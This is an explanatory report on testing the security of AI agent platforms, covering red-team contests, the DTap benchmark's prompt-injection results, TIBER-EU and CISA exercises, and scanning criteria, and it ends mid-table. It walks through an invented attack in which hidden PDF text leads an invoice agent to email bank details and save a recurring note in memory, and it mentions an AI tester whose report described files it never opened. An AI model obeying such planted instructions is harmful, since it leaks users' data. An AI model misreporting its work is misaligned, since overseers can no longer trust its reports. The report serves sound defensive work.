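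Those attacks are now more than a year old. They still give testers good ideas, but resisting them is only weak evidence that a current agent is secure, partly because developers have had time to train their models against published attacks.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the models have become harder to break since the Arena opened in September 2024. The first targets were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually defeat even the best-defended ones within about a day. An attacker today might have to plant hidden text on a scam website, or an image on a forum, and get an agent to come across it while doing something else.

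On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, which is entirely about planted content of this kind. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan scheduled new attack scenarios weekly through November 2.

Companies that run their own tests could copy two of Gray Swan's precautions. Gray Swan requires a human to direct every AI agent in the contest, and bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. It also attacks its own test environments, and has outsiders do the same, to find out whether an agent could escape. July's break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, which is a good reason to check the environment before the exercise starts.

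For platform operators, the main drawback of a red-team contest is that participants attack the organiser's scenarios, not the operator's own platform. A model may do well in the contest and still forward a clerk's invoices to an attacker, because the clerk's platform gives it different tools and wider permissions.

### What an attack success rate means

Chen and colleagues published the DTap results in May 2026. They ran 3,876 attack tasks against eight set-ups, each of which paired a model with an agent framework, the software that runs the model's tools. In 1,998 of these tasks, an outsider planted the attack in content, a tool or a skill, and an innocent user made an ordinary request. In the other 1,878, the user was the attacker. The researchers also ran 2,806 ordinary tasks to measure whether the agents were useful.

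| Framework and model | Planted attacks that succeeded | Hostile-user attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
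| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

Chen and colleagues tuned each attack against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's framework, then replayed the ones that worked, unchanged, against the eight set-ups. The 17.7% in the last row is therefore the share of already successful attacks that also worked on a different agent. It doesn't predict how often an arbitrary attack would succeed. An attacker who tuned the attacks against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 would probably succeed more often. The choice of stand-in may also put the other GPT models on OpenAI's framework at a disadvantage, since they resemble it most.

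A company that chooses a set-up for the clerk by its overall score could also easily pick the wrong one. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 has the lowest overall rate for planted attacks, although the paper's text attributes the lowest rate to Claude Code. But on office workflow tasks, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had a rate of 42.4%, compared with 35.8% for Claude Code and 26.1% for OpenClaw with the older GPT-5.2.

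Chen and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model in most of the set-ups, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.2 as the model, moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of planted attacks by about 11 percentage points. Keeping OpenClaw and replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cut it by about 18 points. For hostile users, the framework had the larger effect, at about 20 points compared with about 10 for the model. Testers should attack the exact combination of framework and model the company will use, and test again if either changes.

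Attack success depended heavily on where the attacker put the instruction. Against GPT-5.4, attacks through a skill succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks through ordinary content, such as emails and documents. The skill figures are uncertain, because the published rates would fit a sample of only 18 tasks. But poisoned tool descriptions also worked more often than ordinary content, at 63.4% against 26.7% with Google's ADK. Agents seem more likely to follow instructions in what their owner installed than in what a stranger sent, which is a strong reason to review skills and connectors before installing them.

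All of these models have newer successors, so the percentages are more useful as an example of method than as a buying guide for December 2026.

A company running its own test has the simpler problem of choosing a denominator for the success rate. Suppose testers try ten goals 20 times each and succeed ten times, all on the goal of getting the agent to forward invoices. The success rate is 5% of attempts, 10% of goals, or 50% for the one goal that worked. All three figures are correct, but only the last shows what to fix. Testers should therefore report each goal separately, along with the number of attempts and whether they adapted the attack to this agent. The section on success criteria covers how many attempts are enough.

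### Testing the defenders, using TIBER-EU

The silent monitoring in IBM's test of the GitHub assistant is a good reason to run an exercise against the defenders as well.

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets out a detailed public method for red-team exercises in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The ECB designed the method for large financial firms, but companies of any size in any sector can use it.

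The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some banks to undergo red-team exercises. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the ECB decides which of the significant banks must take part. DORA's name for the exercises, "threat-led penetration tests", can be confusing, because they have a set goal and the defenders aren't warned, which makes them red-team exercises. A company that supplies agents to a bank could have to take part too, because the scope normally includes important work that the bank has outsourced.

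In a red-team exercise, the company lists the functions it can't do without and the systems that support them. For each system, it sets at least one "flag", a goal the attackers must achieve, such as reading confidential data or altering a record. The attackers may use any part of the company's network to reach a flag. On the clerk's platform, a flag might be changing a bank account number in the supplier list.

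A small control team inside the company runs the exercise. Everyone else, including staff at outside suppliers, is part of the blue team (the defenders) and knows nothing about it. Control team members need access to the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, so that they can stop a worried colleague from calling the police about a simulated attack. The team also uses a code name for the company in its documents. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the exercise and can refuse to recognise it if someone reveals the secret.

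When the target is an agent platform, the company providing the model may notice the attack prompts and suspend the account, so the control team should probably warn a contact at that company in advance.

An outside intelligence firm spends about four to six weeks studying who might attack the company and what those attackers could find out. The company then selects at least three scenarios that together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may go beyond what known attackers have done. An attack through an AI agent could be that scenario if the intelligence firm finds no group already using one.

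The red team then has at least 12 weeks to attack the live systems. It meets the control team and the test manager at least once a week and logs everything it does.

If the red team stalls, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of an internal system. This compensates for the fact that criminals may have months to prepare and no legal limits. The control team and the test manager must both approve a leg-up, and it must be recorded in the log. It can't hand over the flag itself or switch off a security control. Without this help, a red team could spend all 12 weeks trying to get in, and the company would learn nothing about its internal defences.

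When the defenders conclusively catch the red team, the control team looks for a way to continue the exercise in secret. If there is none, the red team and the defenders may finish the scenario together in the open, a practice known as purple teaming.

The red team delivers its report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The defenders write their own report, matching their log entries to the attackers' actions. Both sides then replay the attack step by step and discuss what would have happened with more time or a different response. A purple-team exercise follows, which the ECB made compulsory in its 2025 revision. All of this must happen within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The ECB prefers the red team to remove its tools and restore the systems only afterwards.

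An agent may not do the same thing twice, so a replay on an agent platform depends on saved records. The defenders need the full text the model received, every tool call it made, and the model's version.

The authority confirms that the company ran the exercise properly, and the company writes a plan for repairs. Because nobody passes or fails, a company has one less reason to choose easy scenarios.

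### One attack, two security teams

On August 25, 2026, CISA published an account of two red-team exercises it ran at the same time, one at a government organisation and one at a water company. Starks (2026) reports on them in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*. Both organisations, which CISA does not name, had asked for the test.

| Stage | Government organisation | Water company |
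|---|---|---|
| First access | Staff open phishing emails sent from an internal address | Three people click a malicious link |
| First response | Security staff receive alerts but nobody acts | Security staff isolate the three workstations, in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Next step | The red team continues from the workstations it controls | IT contacts who know about the test give the red team equivalent access |
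| Spread | Sensitive business systems and cloud services | The same, and then a gateway close to the industrial control systems |
| Final response | None | Security staff detect the red team at the gateway and isolate it |

IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the red team got into the government organisation through a web application that still had its default passwords. The team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address, which gave it access to four workstations. A badly configured certificate service then issued it certificates in the names of privileged users, which were enough to take over the whole Windows network. The team also found unencrypted passwords and cloud keys with no expiry date, and read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

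The security tools had raised alerts of low and medium severity, but thousands of false alarms, some rated higher, hid them. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it. Because it never detected the breach itself, there is no time-to-detect figure, and a report should say so instead of leaving a blank.

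The water company was very good at spotting the first intrusion but much less good at limiting what an intruder could do next. Once the red team had its replacement workstation, it took full control of that network too, so it is generous to say the company passed. Without that workstation, CISA would have missed this weakness.

The two volunteers make an unusually good comparison because the same red team attacked both in much the same way, so the different outcomes were probably due in large part to the defenders. However, two volunteers can't represent their sectors.

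CISA found that neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens or used Microsoft's Conditional Access, which can restrict how an account logs in, for accounts that belong to programs. These weaknesses would matter even more on an agent platform, because agents constantly work through such accounts and tokens. If an attacker has hijacked the clerk's agent, changing the clerk's password may leave the mail connector's token working.

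In an earlier assessment, which began in 2023, CISA's red team broke into a US federal agency and went unnoticed for five months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* lists the agency's failure to analyse security alerts daily among its weaknesses. After that exercise, too, the red team and the defenders worked together.

### From a poisoned document to a data leak

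This invented scenario tests both the clerk's agent and the people who watch it. To capture the flag, the red team must get a file of supplier bank details into a mailbox it controls. The control team consists of the finance director, the head of security and one platform engineer. It puts a file of fake details containing a canary string on the shared drive, so that no real data leaves the company.

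| Step | What happens | Signal the defenders should see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red team emails a supplier statement to the accounts mailbox. White text in the PDF tells the agent to send the bank details file to the supplier "for verification". | A first-time sender with a newly registered domain; text in the PDF that does not show on the page |
| 2 | The clerk asks the agent to check this month's statements, and it opens the PDF. | A log entry showing that the session now contains outside content, and from which document |
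| 3 | The agent searches the shared drive and opens the bank details file. | A file search that the clerk's request did not call for; an alert on the canary file |
| 4 | The agent saves a note to send the same supplier an updated file every month. | A change to the agent's memory in a session that has read outside content |
| 5 | The agent emails the file. | An attachment going to a first-time recipient; the canary string in outgoing mail |
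| 6 | In a later session, the agent finds the note and sends the file again. | The same unusual recipient, with no new email to explain it |

Apart from the canary alerts, most of these signals are weak on their own. Accounts departments hear from new senders every day, and minor alerts can be missed among false ones, as happened at the government organisation in CISA's test. The sequence is much more suspicious, because few legitimate tasks involve reading a stranger's document, opening a file of bank details and then emailing an address the company has never used.

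To see that sequence, the defenders need a rule that connects the events by a session number that appears in the mail, file and platform logs. If the file server records only that "invoice-agent" opened a file, they will need a long time to work out which clerk's session it was and which document caused the agent to open the file.

After recognising the attack, the defenders should cancel the mail connector's token, stop the session, remove the PDF from the mailbox, and then look for other sessions that opened it. Step 6 tests whether they also found the note saved in the agent's memory. If they delete the email but leave the note, there will be a second leak.

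The agent may well refuse the hidden instruction. The red team should then reword it and try again, up to a limit agreed in advance. If the agent still refuses, that is a good result for its behaviour, but the exercise has not yet tested the defenders. The control team can then give the red team a leg-up by letting it search the files and send the email through the agent's own account. The report should state that the agent refused and that a person performed those steps. If a mail filter stops the first email, the control team can place it in the mailbox by hand.

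The red team records when each step happened, and the defenders later add when an alert appeared and when a person understood it. Suppose the email arrives at 9:00 on Monday, the file leaves at 14:10, and an analyst recognises the attack at 11:00 on Tuesday. The time to detect is 26 hours, counted from the email's arrival. The data had been gone for almost 21 of those hours, so the report should give both figures.

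### Limits of red-team exercises

A red team tries only a few attack routes. The ECB asks for three scenarios and describes the exercises as snapshots, not comprehensive assessments. If the red team in the example fails to get the bank details through a PDF, the company still doesn't know whether the team could have succeeded through a calendar invitation or a malicious skill.

The exercises are also slow and expensive. A TIBER-EU exercise lasts well over a year if it uses the full six months of preparation, the minimum 12 weeks of attack and the time allowed for planning and reports. DTap took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus around $120,000 in model usage fees. The platform is open source, so others can reuse that work. A small supplier could run just the poisoned-document scenario in a week or two, which would be far better than postponing a full exercise indefinitely.

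Results depend heavily on who does the attacking. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models now that the work has become more technical. Formal qualifications may not identify the best attackers, as the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson also thinks a beginner, even one with no technical background, could become fairly competent without years of experience. A company might therefore train its own staff to attack its agents' behaviour, but it should be more careful about who attacks its live network. The ECB sets strict requirements for those testers because a mistake could crash a critical system or expose its data.

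Ready-made attacks often require tools the agent doesn't have. An attack written for an agent with PayPal will fail against the clerk's agent, which has only a ledger. That failure will lower the attack success rate, but it isn't evidence that the agent is secure. Before using a ready-made attack, testers should ask the agent to do something harmless that needs the same tools. If the agent can't, they should rewrite the attack for the tools it has or leave the attack out of the count.

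## What each test finds, misses and costs

An organisation that can't afford all four tests needs to know how much they overlap. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary software. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, tried four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

### Four techniques on one system

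Two of the techniques were manual. For systematic testing, students and researchers wrote test cases from an OWASP standard and worked through them. For exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course attacked the running application however they chose. Of the other two, one used static tools, which read the source code, and the other used dynamic tools, which test the running application. These correspond roughly to code review and vulnerability scanning. Both manual techniques are penetration testing without access to the code, and none of the four was a red-team exercise.

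| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Unique to this technique | Vulnerabilities per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities in total, but only 30 were found by more than one technique. The static tools found 823, and other techniques found only one of these, a setting that made error pages reveal details of the system. Skipping a technique would therefore have meant missing nearly everything it found. Without exploratory testing, the project would have missed at least 110 of the 150 severe injection flaws.

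Exploratory testing also found the largest number of severe vulnerabilities, but only because Elder and colleagues downgraded 233 of the static tools' findings. The tools had rated these flaws as high severity or worse because they might let a hostile website send requests through a logged-in user's browser. Elder and colleagues moved them to the lower class because they judged that each one posed little risk on its own. Under the tools' original ratings, the static tools would have led with 375 severe vulnerabilities. The decision looks sensible, but anyone comparing tests by their number of severe findings should check who assigned the severities.

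The hourly rates come from coursework, with twelve results for each technique. They equal one vulnerability every 27 minutes for exploratory testing and one every 109 minutes for dynamic tools. However, *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (Elder, 2021) reports that the students did their exploratory testing at the end of the course, and several said it helped that they knew more about security and OpenMRS by then. Experience matters with tools too. The researchers found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour with the static tools, far more than the students did.

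Eight of the twelve student teams whose comments the researchers analysed called effort a drawback of manual testing, and none called it an advantage, even though the teams' own figures from the same assignment showed that exploratory manual testing was the fastest technique. A manager who asks staff which test is quickest may also get an answer that contradicts their recorded times.

### The disagreement about speed

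Elder and colleagues were repeating a 2013 study by Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which covered three health record systems of less than half a million lines each. Both studies found that static tools produced the longest list of findings and that no technique could replace the others, but their results on speed were completely different. In the 2013 study, a dynamic tool found 71 vulnerabilities an hour on one system and 22 an hour on another. Exploratory testers found 0.4 an hour on the first system and none in 15 hours on the second.

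Elder and colleagues suspect that the two teams counted vulnerabilities differently. On OpenMRS, the dynamic tools raised 787 genuine alerts from only 23 vulnerabilities, or about 34 alerts each. By a rough calculation, if the students had counted every alert as a vulnerability, their rate would have been roughly 19 an hour instead of 0.55, close to the earlier study's 22. Different counting doesn't explain why the earlier study's exploratory testers were so much slower. The later study had 62 people who had just taken a security course, which probably helped.

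Both studies also overstate the tools' efficiency, because their hourly rates include the time people spent reviewing results but not the time they spent getting the tools to run.

This evidence doesn't establish how the tests compare on an agent platform. OpenMRS is an ordinary web application, so testing it can't show how well each technique finds flaws specific to agents, such as following instructions hidden in an email. Data collection began in 2020, before capable AI tools for code review and security testing existed. The study also tested only one system, which is too few for a general ranking. Elder and colleagues estimate that a statistically sound comparison of how much each technique finds would require testing at least 10 to 20 more applications, which they consider impractical.

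### Comparisons on agent software

Research on agent software has mostly compared automated checks with one another. Eykholt and colleagues attacked two IBM-tested products but examined only the code and design of OpenClaw, so differences in the results could come from either the test method or the system tested.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* used two methods on the same nine vulnerable servers, as the section on code review describes, but its sandbox's perfect score is weak evidence that the sandbox can identify specific flaws. The tool reports risky abilities, such as running commands. Five of the servers received the same sandbox score, although their planted flaws ranged from outdated packages to hidden instructions. The sandbox probably detected an ability that all five shared, not the flaw planted in each.

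The largest comparisons cover skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three checks on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal pools the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser searches code and text for patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess a skill's instructions and permissions. Only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three checks, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one.

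Koc and colleagues think the checks disagree because they examine different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry labeled suspicious but only 6.8% of those it labeled malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. Their explanation is plausible, since VirusTotal's antivirus engines scan for harmful files and SkillSpector checks for excessive authority. But the registry's verdicts came from an AI model that was given the results of all three checks, so they can't show which check was right.

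For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people with security experience label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing any scanner results. Of the skills these reviewers thought needed human review, a language-model scanner caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and a static analyser 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates describe a pool of only 276 skills, but they are a good reason not to assume that when tools disagree, each catches what the others miss.

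Conventional code checkers can miss prompt injection. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested three of them on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The checkers caught between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt-injection patterns. A tool made for agents may not do better. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious MCP servers, and the specialised scanner mcp-scan detected four. That result is more than a year old, so a buyer should repeat the test with a current scanner.

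### The trade-offs

In the table, (J) marks a judgement. The two kinds of red-team exercise have separate rows because their costs and risks are so different.

| Test | Layers reached | New or known flaws | Proof of exploitability | False alarms | Risk of disruption | Skill needed | Cost | Delay before results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security code review | Connectors, skills, stored settings | Both | None until someone runs the attack | 2% to 98% of reports from static tools | None (J) | Low to start a tool, high to judge its reports (J) | Over 20 hours per static tool on OpenMRS | Under an hour for a static tool, days for people (J) |
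| Vulnerability scanning | Infrastructure; agent behaviour if it sends stock prompts | Mostly known | From direct checks, not from version matches | 5% and 91% for two dynamic tools | Low, higher if it sends hostile input (J) | Moderate, mainly to set up logins | Often free tools, plus staff time | Hours |
| Penetration test | Infrastructure, connectors, agent behaviour | Both | Yes | Few from the best people, nearly half from one AI tester | Moderate, low on a copy (J) | High | $2,000 for up to ten hours of testing | One to two weeks |
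| Red-team exercise on agent behaviour | Model, agent behaviour, tools | Mostly new (J) | Yes, if testers check what the agent did | Many if text rules judge the replies | Low on a copy (J) | Moderate (J) | Staff time and model usage | Hours to weeks |
| Red-team exercise on defenders | Any layer, plus staff | Both | Yes | Few (J) | High, because it uses live systems (J) | Very high | Months of specialist work | More than 12 weeks |

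The ranges in the false-alarm column are wide because the rate depends on the tool, its settings and the target. Only 2% of the static tools' alerts on OpenMRS were false, compared with 74% to 98% in the earlier health record studies. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a static scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings. The scanning software dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms, most of which concerned broad privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose.

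Tuning a scanner can make it much more accurate. In the OpenMRS study, only 9% of one dynamic tool's alerts were correct, largely because of a single rule for path traversal. Without that rule, 69% would have been correct. An operator should therefore try a new scanner on its own platform and switch off the worst rules before deciding whether to keep it.

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code*, say that dynamic tools don't produce false alarms. They are writing about tools that run C programs until something fails, and a failure is real evidence of a weakness. Their claim is compatible with the OpenMRS results because a web scanner often has to infer a flaw from the wording of a reply. The table's scan times for a large codebase, under an hour for a static tool and several hours for a dynamic one, are also their estimates.

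Automated testing of a running system sometimes also finds new flaws. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 live MCP servers with a tool that probed how they behaved, rather than just matching version numbers. Afterwards, 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's advisory database.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says effective testing may require knowledge of application and cloud security, access management, attacks on machine learning, prompt design, data governance and the business the system serves. Few people know all of this, so a buyer should ask who on the testing team covers the agent and who covers the servers.

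### What the money buys

Software licences are often the smallest cost of testing. Noumi and colleagues list the dynamic scanner ZAP and the red-teaming tool PyRIT as free, although PyRIT's users pay for the models it calls. They still give ZAP their highest score for the engineering effort required, because its designers expected a person to handle the login. Prowler, which checks cloud settings, takes one command to run, but getting it read-only access can take weeks in a company with strict approval rules.

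Elder and colleagues spent more than 20 hours on each static tool and on one of the dynamic tools. At $60 an hour, the professional rate in the university comparison described under penetration testing, that is at least $1,200 per tool. So the first thorough run of a free scanner can cost more than half the $2,000 that each professional in that comparison received for a short penetration test. Later runs should be much cheaper, because staff have already set up the tool and sorted the first batch of alerts.

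A red-team exercise against the defenders costs much more. One person working full time at $60 an hour for the ECB's minimum of 12 weeks would cost about $28,800, excluding the rest of the red team, the intelligence firm, the control team and the report. Specialists probably also charge more than $60 an hour.

AI testers often cost less per hour than human testers, as the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS did, but someone still has to check their reports. AI testers also need limits. A scan that Noumi and colleagues ran took six hours, though it normally finished within one, because one of its tools had no time limit.

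### Six flaws and where they would turn up first

Suppose the supplier of the clerk's invoice agent has six flaws and plans to run every test.

A dependency scan should be the first check for outdated libraries. It compares package lists with published advisories and can run whenever a developer changes the code. None of the 1,033 vulnerabilities found in the OpenMRS study involved an outdated component, because the researchers had left out tools that check third-party packages. Penetration testers might notice an old library, but searching for one is a poor use of their time.

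A vulnerability scan run without a login would be the first test to find a console left open to the internet, because the scanner tries the same address a stranger would. A code reviewer could read all the console's code without learning that it was exposed.

Code review is better suited than the other tests to finding a weak command filter, because a list of forbidden commands should make any reviewer suspicious. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that AI models also often find command injection cleanly. Snyk measured the models against findings from its own code scanner, so the scanner's perfect score in the same test is not evidence of its accuracy. A penetration tester could find the filter's weakness by trial and error and would then show what an attacker could reach, as IBM's testers did with the GitHub assistant.

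The cause of a cross-customer data leak determines which test is likely to find it first. If a function opens a file without checking whose it is, a code reviewer should see the mistake. If data stays behind in a shared container after a session ends, a penetration test with two invented customers will probably reveal it first. An ordinary scanner is a poor choice for either because it generally has no information about which customer is supposed to own a record. On OpenMRS, the dynamic tools found one minor access-control flaw, while exploratory testers found 15 severe ones.

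Finding out whether an agent obeys planted instructions calls for a red-team exercise on its behaviour. A scan with stock prompts is also worth running, because it may find the problem sooner if the agent obeys crude instructions. If the agent is more resistant, the red team has to adapt the wording and try several entry points.

A red-team exercise can show that nobody reads an alert, which the other three tests will miss. A reviewer can confirm that the alert exists, and a penetration tester may set it off, but staff who know about the test have little reason to respond as they normally would. The government organisation that CISA attacked had working alerts and never acted on them. The supplier needn't wait for a 12-week exercise to check whether its staff respond. One authorised person could open a canary file without warning the security staff and time how long they take to call.

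### One AI tester or four tests?

An AI system that can read code, scan a server and attack an agent may leave little reason to buy four separate tests. Noumi and colleagues see the main attraction of a single planning program as its potential to connect findings from different tests. For example, it might find a dangerous function in the mail connector, confirm that the function is reachable on the running server, and show that text in an invoice can make the agent call it. Separate teams might report these as three unrelated findings of modest severity.

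*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* similarly argues for connecting penetration testing with AI red-teaming. It considers a penetration test incomplete if the test examines the infrastructure but ignores how an attacker could influence the system's behaviour. It treats a red-team scenario as a penetration-test finding when the tester shows a feasible way to exert that influence and links the resulting behaviour to a failure of the system's purpose. This argument is persuasive for agents because their worst flaws often combine an easily manipulated model with a badly protected tool.

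*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system meant to cut weeks of red-teaming work to hours. A person states the goals, and an AI agent chooses, runs and analyses the attacks. In the case study, the system attacks Meta's Llama Scout, which is a model and not a platform with connectors, customers and security staff.

Penetration testers already use AI but don't trust it to work alone. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), a survey of 167 testers, 95.2% had used language-model tools in the past year. Only 44.2% of answers about analysing vulnerabilities and choosing where to attack rated the tools capable of finishing the job with little or no human checking. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that a basic AI agent was not yet a suitable replacement for older code scanners, though the stronger AI reviewers described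 under code review do much better.

The best technical reason for keeping some separation is that one model may repeat its own mistakes. In an example from Noumi and colleagues with assumed error rates, 50 of 1,000 attacks on an agent succeed. A crude scorer catches 45 of them but also reports 285 failed attacks as successes, so only 14% of its 330 reports are right. If a second judge checks those reports and keeps 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false ones, about 38 real and 29 false reports remain, and 57% are right.

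That improvement requires the judge to make different mistakes from the scorer. If it makes exactly the same ones, the figure stays at 14%. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend a judge from a different model provider, or one that uses a different kind of evidence. The same reasoning applies to code review and penetration testing, because a model that misses a flaw when reading the code may not try to attack it later.

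An AI can also lose track of its evidence during a single long session. One scan by Noumi and colleagues ended with a report that contradicted its earlier findings and described files the AI had never opened. They calculate that a model that can hold 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) will start losing its early records during the seventh stage if its standing instructions take up 12,000 tokens and each stage adds about 28,000. To prevent this, they gave each stage to a separate, short-lived agent that saves its evidence and passes on a summary of about 1,500 tokens.

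Some differences between tests come from what the testers and defenders know. A tester who has read the source code can't show what an outsider would find without it, and an attack can't surprise defenders who receive the tester's findings every day. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* says that structured tools could automate much of what people now call AI red-teaming, but that true red-teaming requires more than technical skill, including varied, highly realistic scenarios.

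One AI system can therefore reasonably do the code review, the scanning and much of the penetration test, provided that a different model or a person confirms its findings. The red-team exercise against the defenders should stay separate and secret. The combined report should list which kinds of test the system ran on which parts of the platform. Otherwise, a supplier could buy a "complete AI security test" that never sent the agent a hostile email, and readers couldn't tell from the findings that this was left out.

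## Success criteria and how to set them

The simplest success criterion for a security test is "no critical findings". It is easy to write into a contract and to check against a report. But an insecure platform can also meet it if the testers had very little to examine, or if someone rated the worst flaw "high" instead of "critical".

### What "no critical findings" depends on

Several parties may rate the severity of the same flaw. The software's maker usually publishes a CVSS score, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may publish another, and some scanners use their own scales. For a flaw in a company's private code, the tester's judgement may be the only rating. Ratings can differ widely, as Garrity found when comparing Claude's ratings with software maintainers' ratings. If an organisation can choose which rating to use, it can pass by choosing the lowest.

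A CVSS score can also fail to reflect how dangerous a flaw is on a particular platform. In the path traversal flaw from the section on code review, a hidden line in an emailed invoice makes the agent read out the mail connector's token. Under CVSS version 3.1, a scorer would probably say that the attacker works over a network, needs no account and faces no special obstacle. A user has to take part, because the clerk asks the agent to open the invoice, and the loss of confidentiality is high. These answers give a medium score of 6.5. If the scorer also decides that the flaw endangers a separate system, the mail server, the score rises to 7.4, which is high.

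Neither score is critical. But if the supplier of the invoice agent uses one mail token for all its customers, one email could open the mailboxes of several hundred companies. A score can also overstate the risk, as with the isolated Langflow test machine in the section on scanning. CVSS has optional environmental measures for adjusting a score to local conditions. The score in a public advisory normally leaves them out, so someone who knows the platform has to apply them.

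Narrowing the scope is an even easier way to pass. A supplier could exclude the mail connector because another company runs the mail server, or leave out the agent's behaviour because it is "a model problem". Between the draft report and the final one, the supplier may also push for a lower rating by arguing that a flaw is hard to exploit, which is sometimes true. A tester can also split one attack into three medium findings, even though together they let a stranger read the finance director's mail. The report should rate each demonstrated attack as a whole and list every changed rating with the old value, the reason and the name of the person who changed it.

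A report with no critical findings shows only that these testers, with the access and time they had, found nothing in scope that they rated critical. The spread of results among the ten professionals in the university comparison suggests that a different tester might have found something.

### The pass mark for payment cards

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, has a stricter and more precise rule. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, an external scan generally passes if it finds no vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. It must also find nothing that causes an automatic failure, such as a default account and password. The attachment flaw, which scores 6.5, would cause the scan to fail if the scanner could find it.

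A scanning company approved by the council, not the operator, does the external scan and rates these findings. It must take its scores from a fixed list of sources, which Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* orders as the NVD's version 3.1 score, then 3.0, then 2.0, and only then a score the company calculates itself. One failing finding fails the whole scan. Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status* lists software its maker no longer supports as an automatic failure. The NVD no longer scores every CVE promptly, so scanning companies probably have to calculate more scores themselves, and two of them could disagree about the same flaw.

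The rules for internal scans leave much more to the organisation. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains that the organisation ranks its own vulnerabilities and must resolve those it considers critical or high-risk. It must install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of their release, but can set its own timetable for everything else in a documented risk analysis. Young's slides give the reason as "Severity ≠ Risk without context", which is the problem with the attachment flaw. But the same freedom lets an operator rank an inconvenient flaw as medium. Passing either kind of scan also shows little about the agent's behaviour.

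The council also accepts that a single clean scan may be impossible. A company may fix everything a scan found, scan again, and discover flaws that became public in the meantime. The company can then combine the results of several scans to show that it found and fixed each flaw in time, as long as the repeated failures don't come from poor repairs.

### Adding a deadline

Any criterion that counts open flaws on one day can give a different result the next, even if the system hasn't changed. For example, a Langflow server with no critical findings on October 27, 2026 could have had two on October 28, when IBM published its bulletin. Newer criteria therefore combine severity with a deadline for fixing, because an operator can control how quickly it responds but not when others discover flaws.

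The main American example is Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued to federal agencies on June 10. Agencies set each deadline by asking four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the vulnerable system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, up to and including exploitation?
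- Does a successful attack give total control of the software, or disclose everything on the system, rather than giving partial control?

The CVSS score is not among them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to a fairly simple pattern:

| "Yes" answers | Time to fix |
|---|---|
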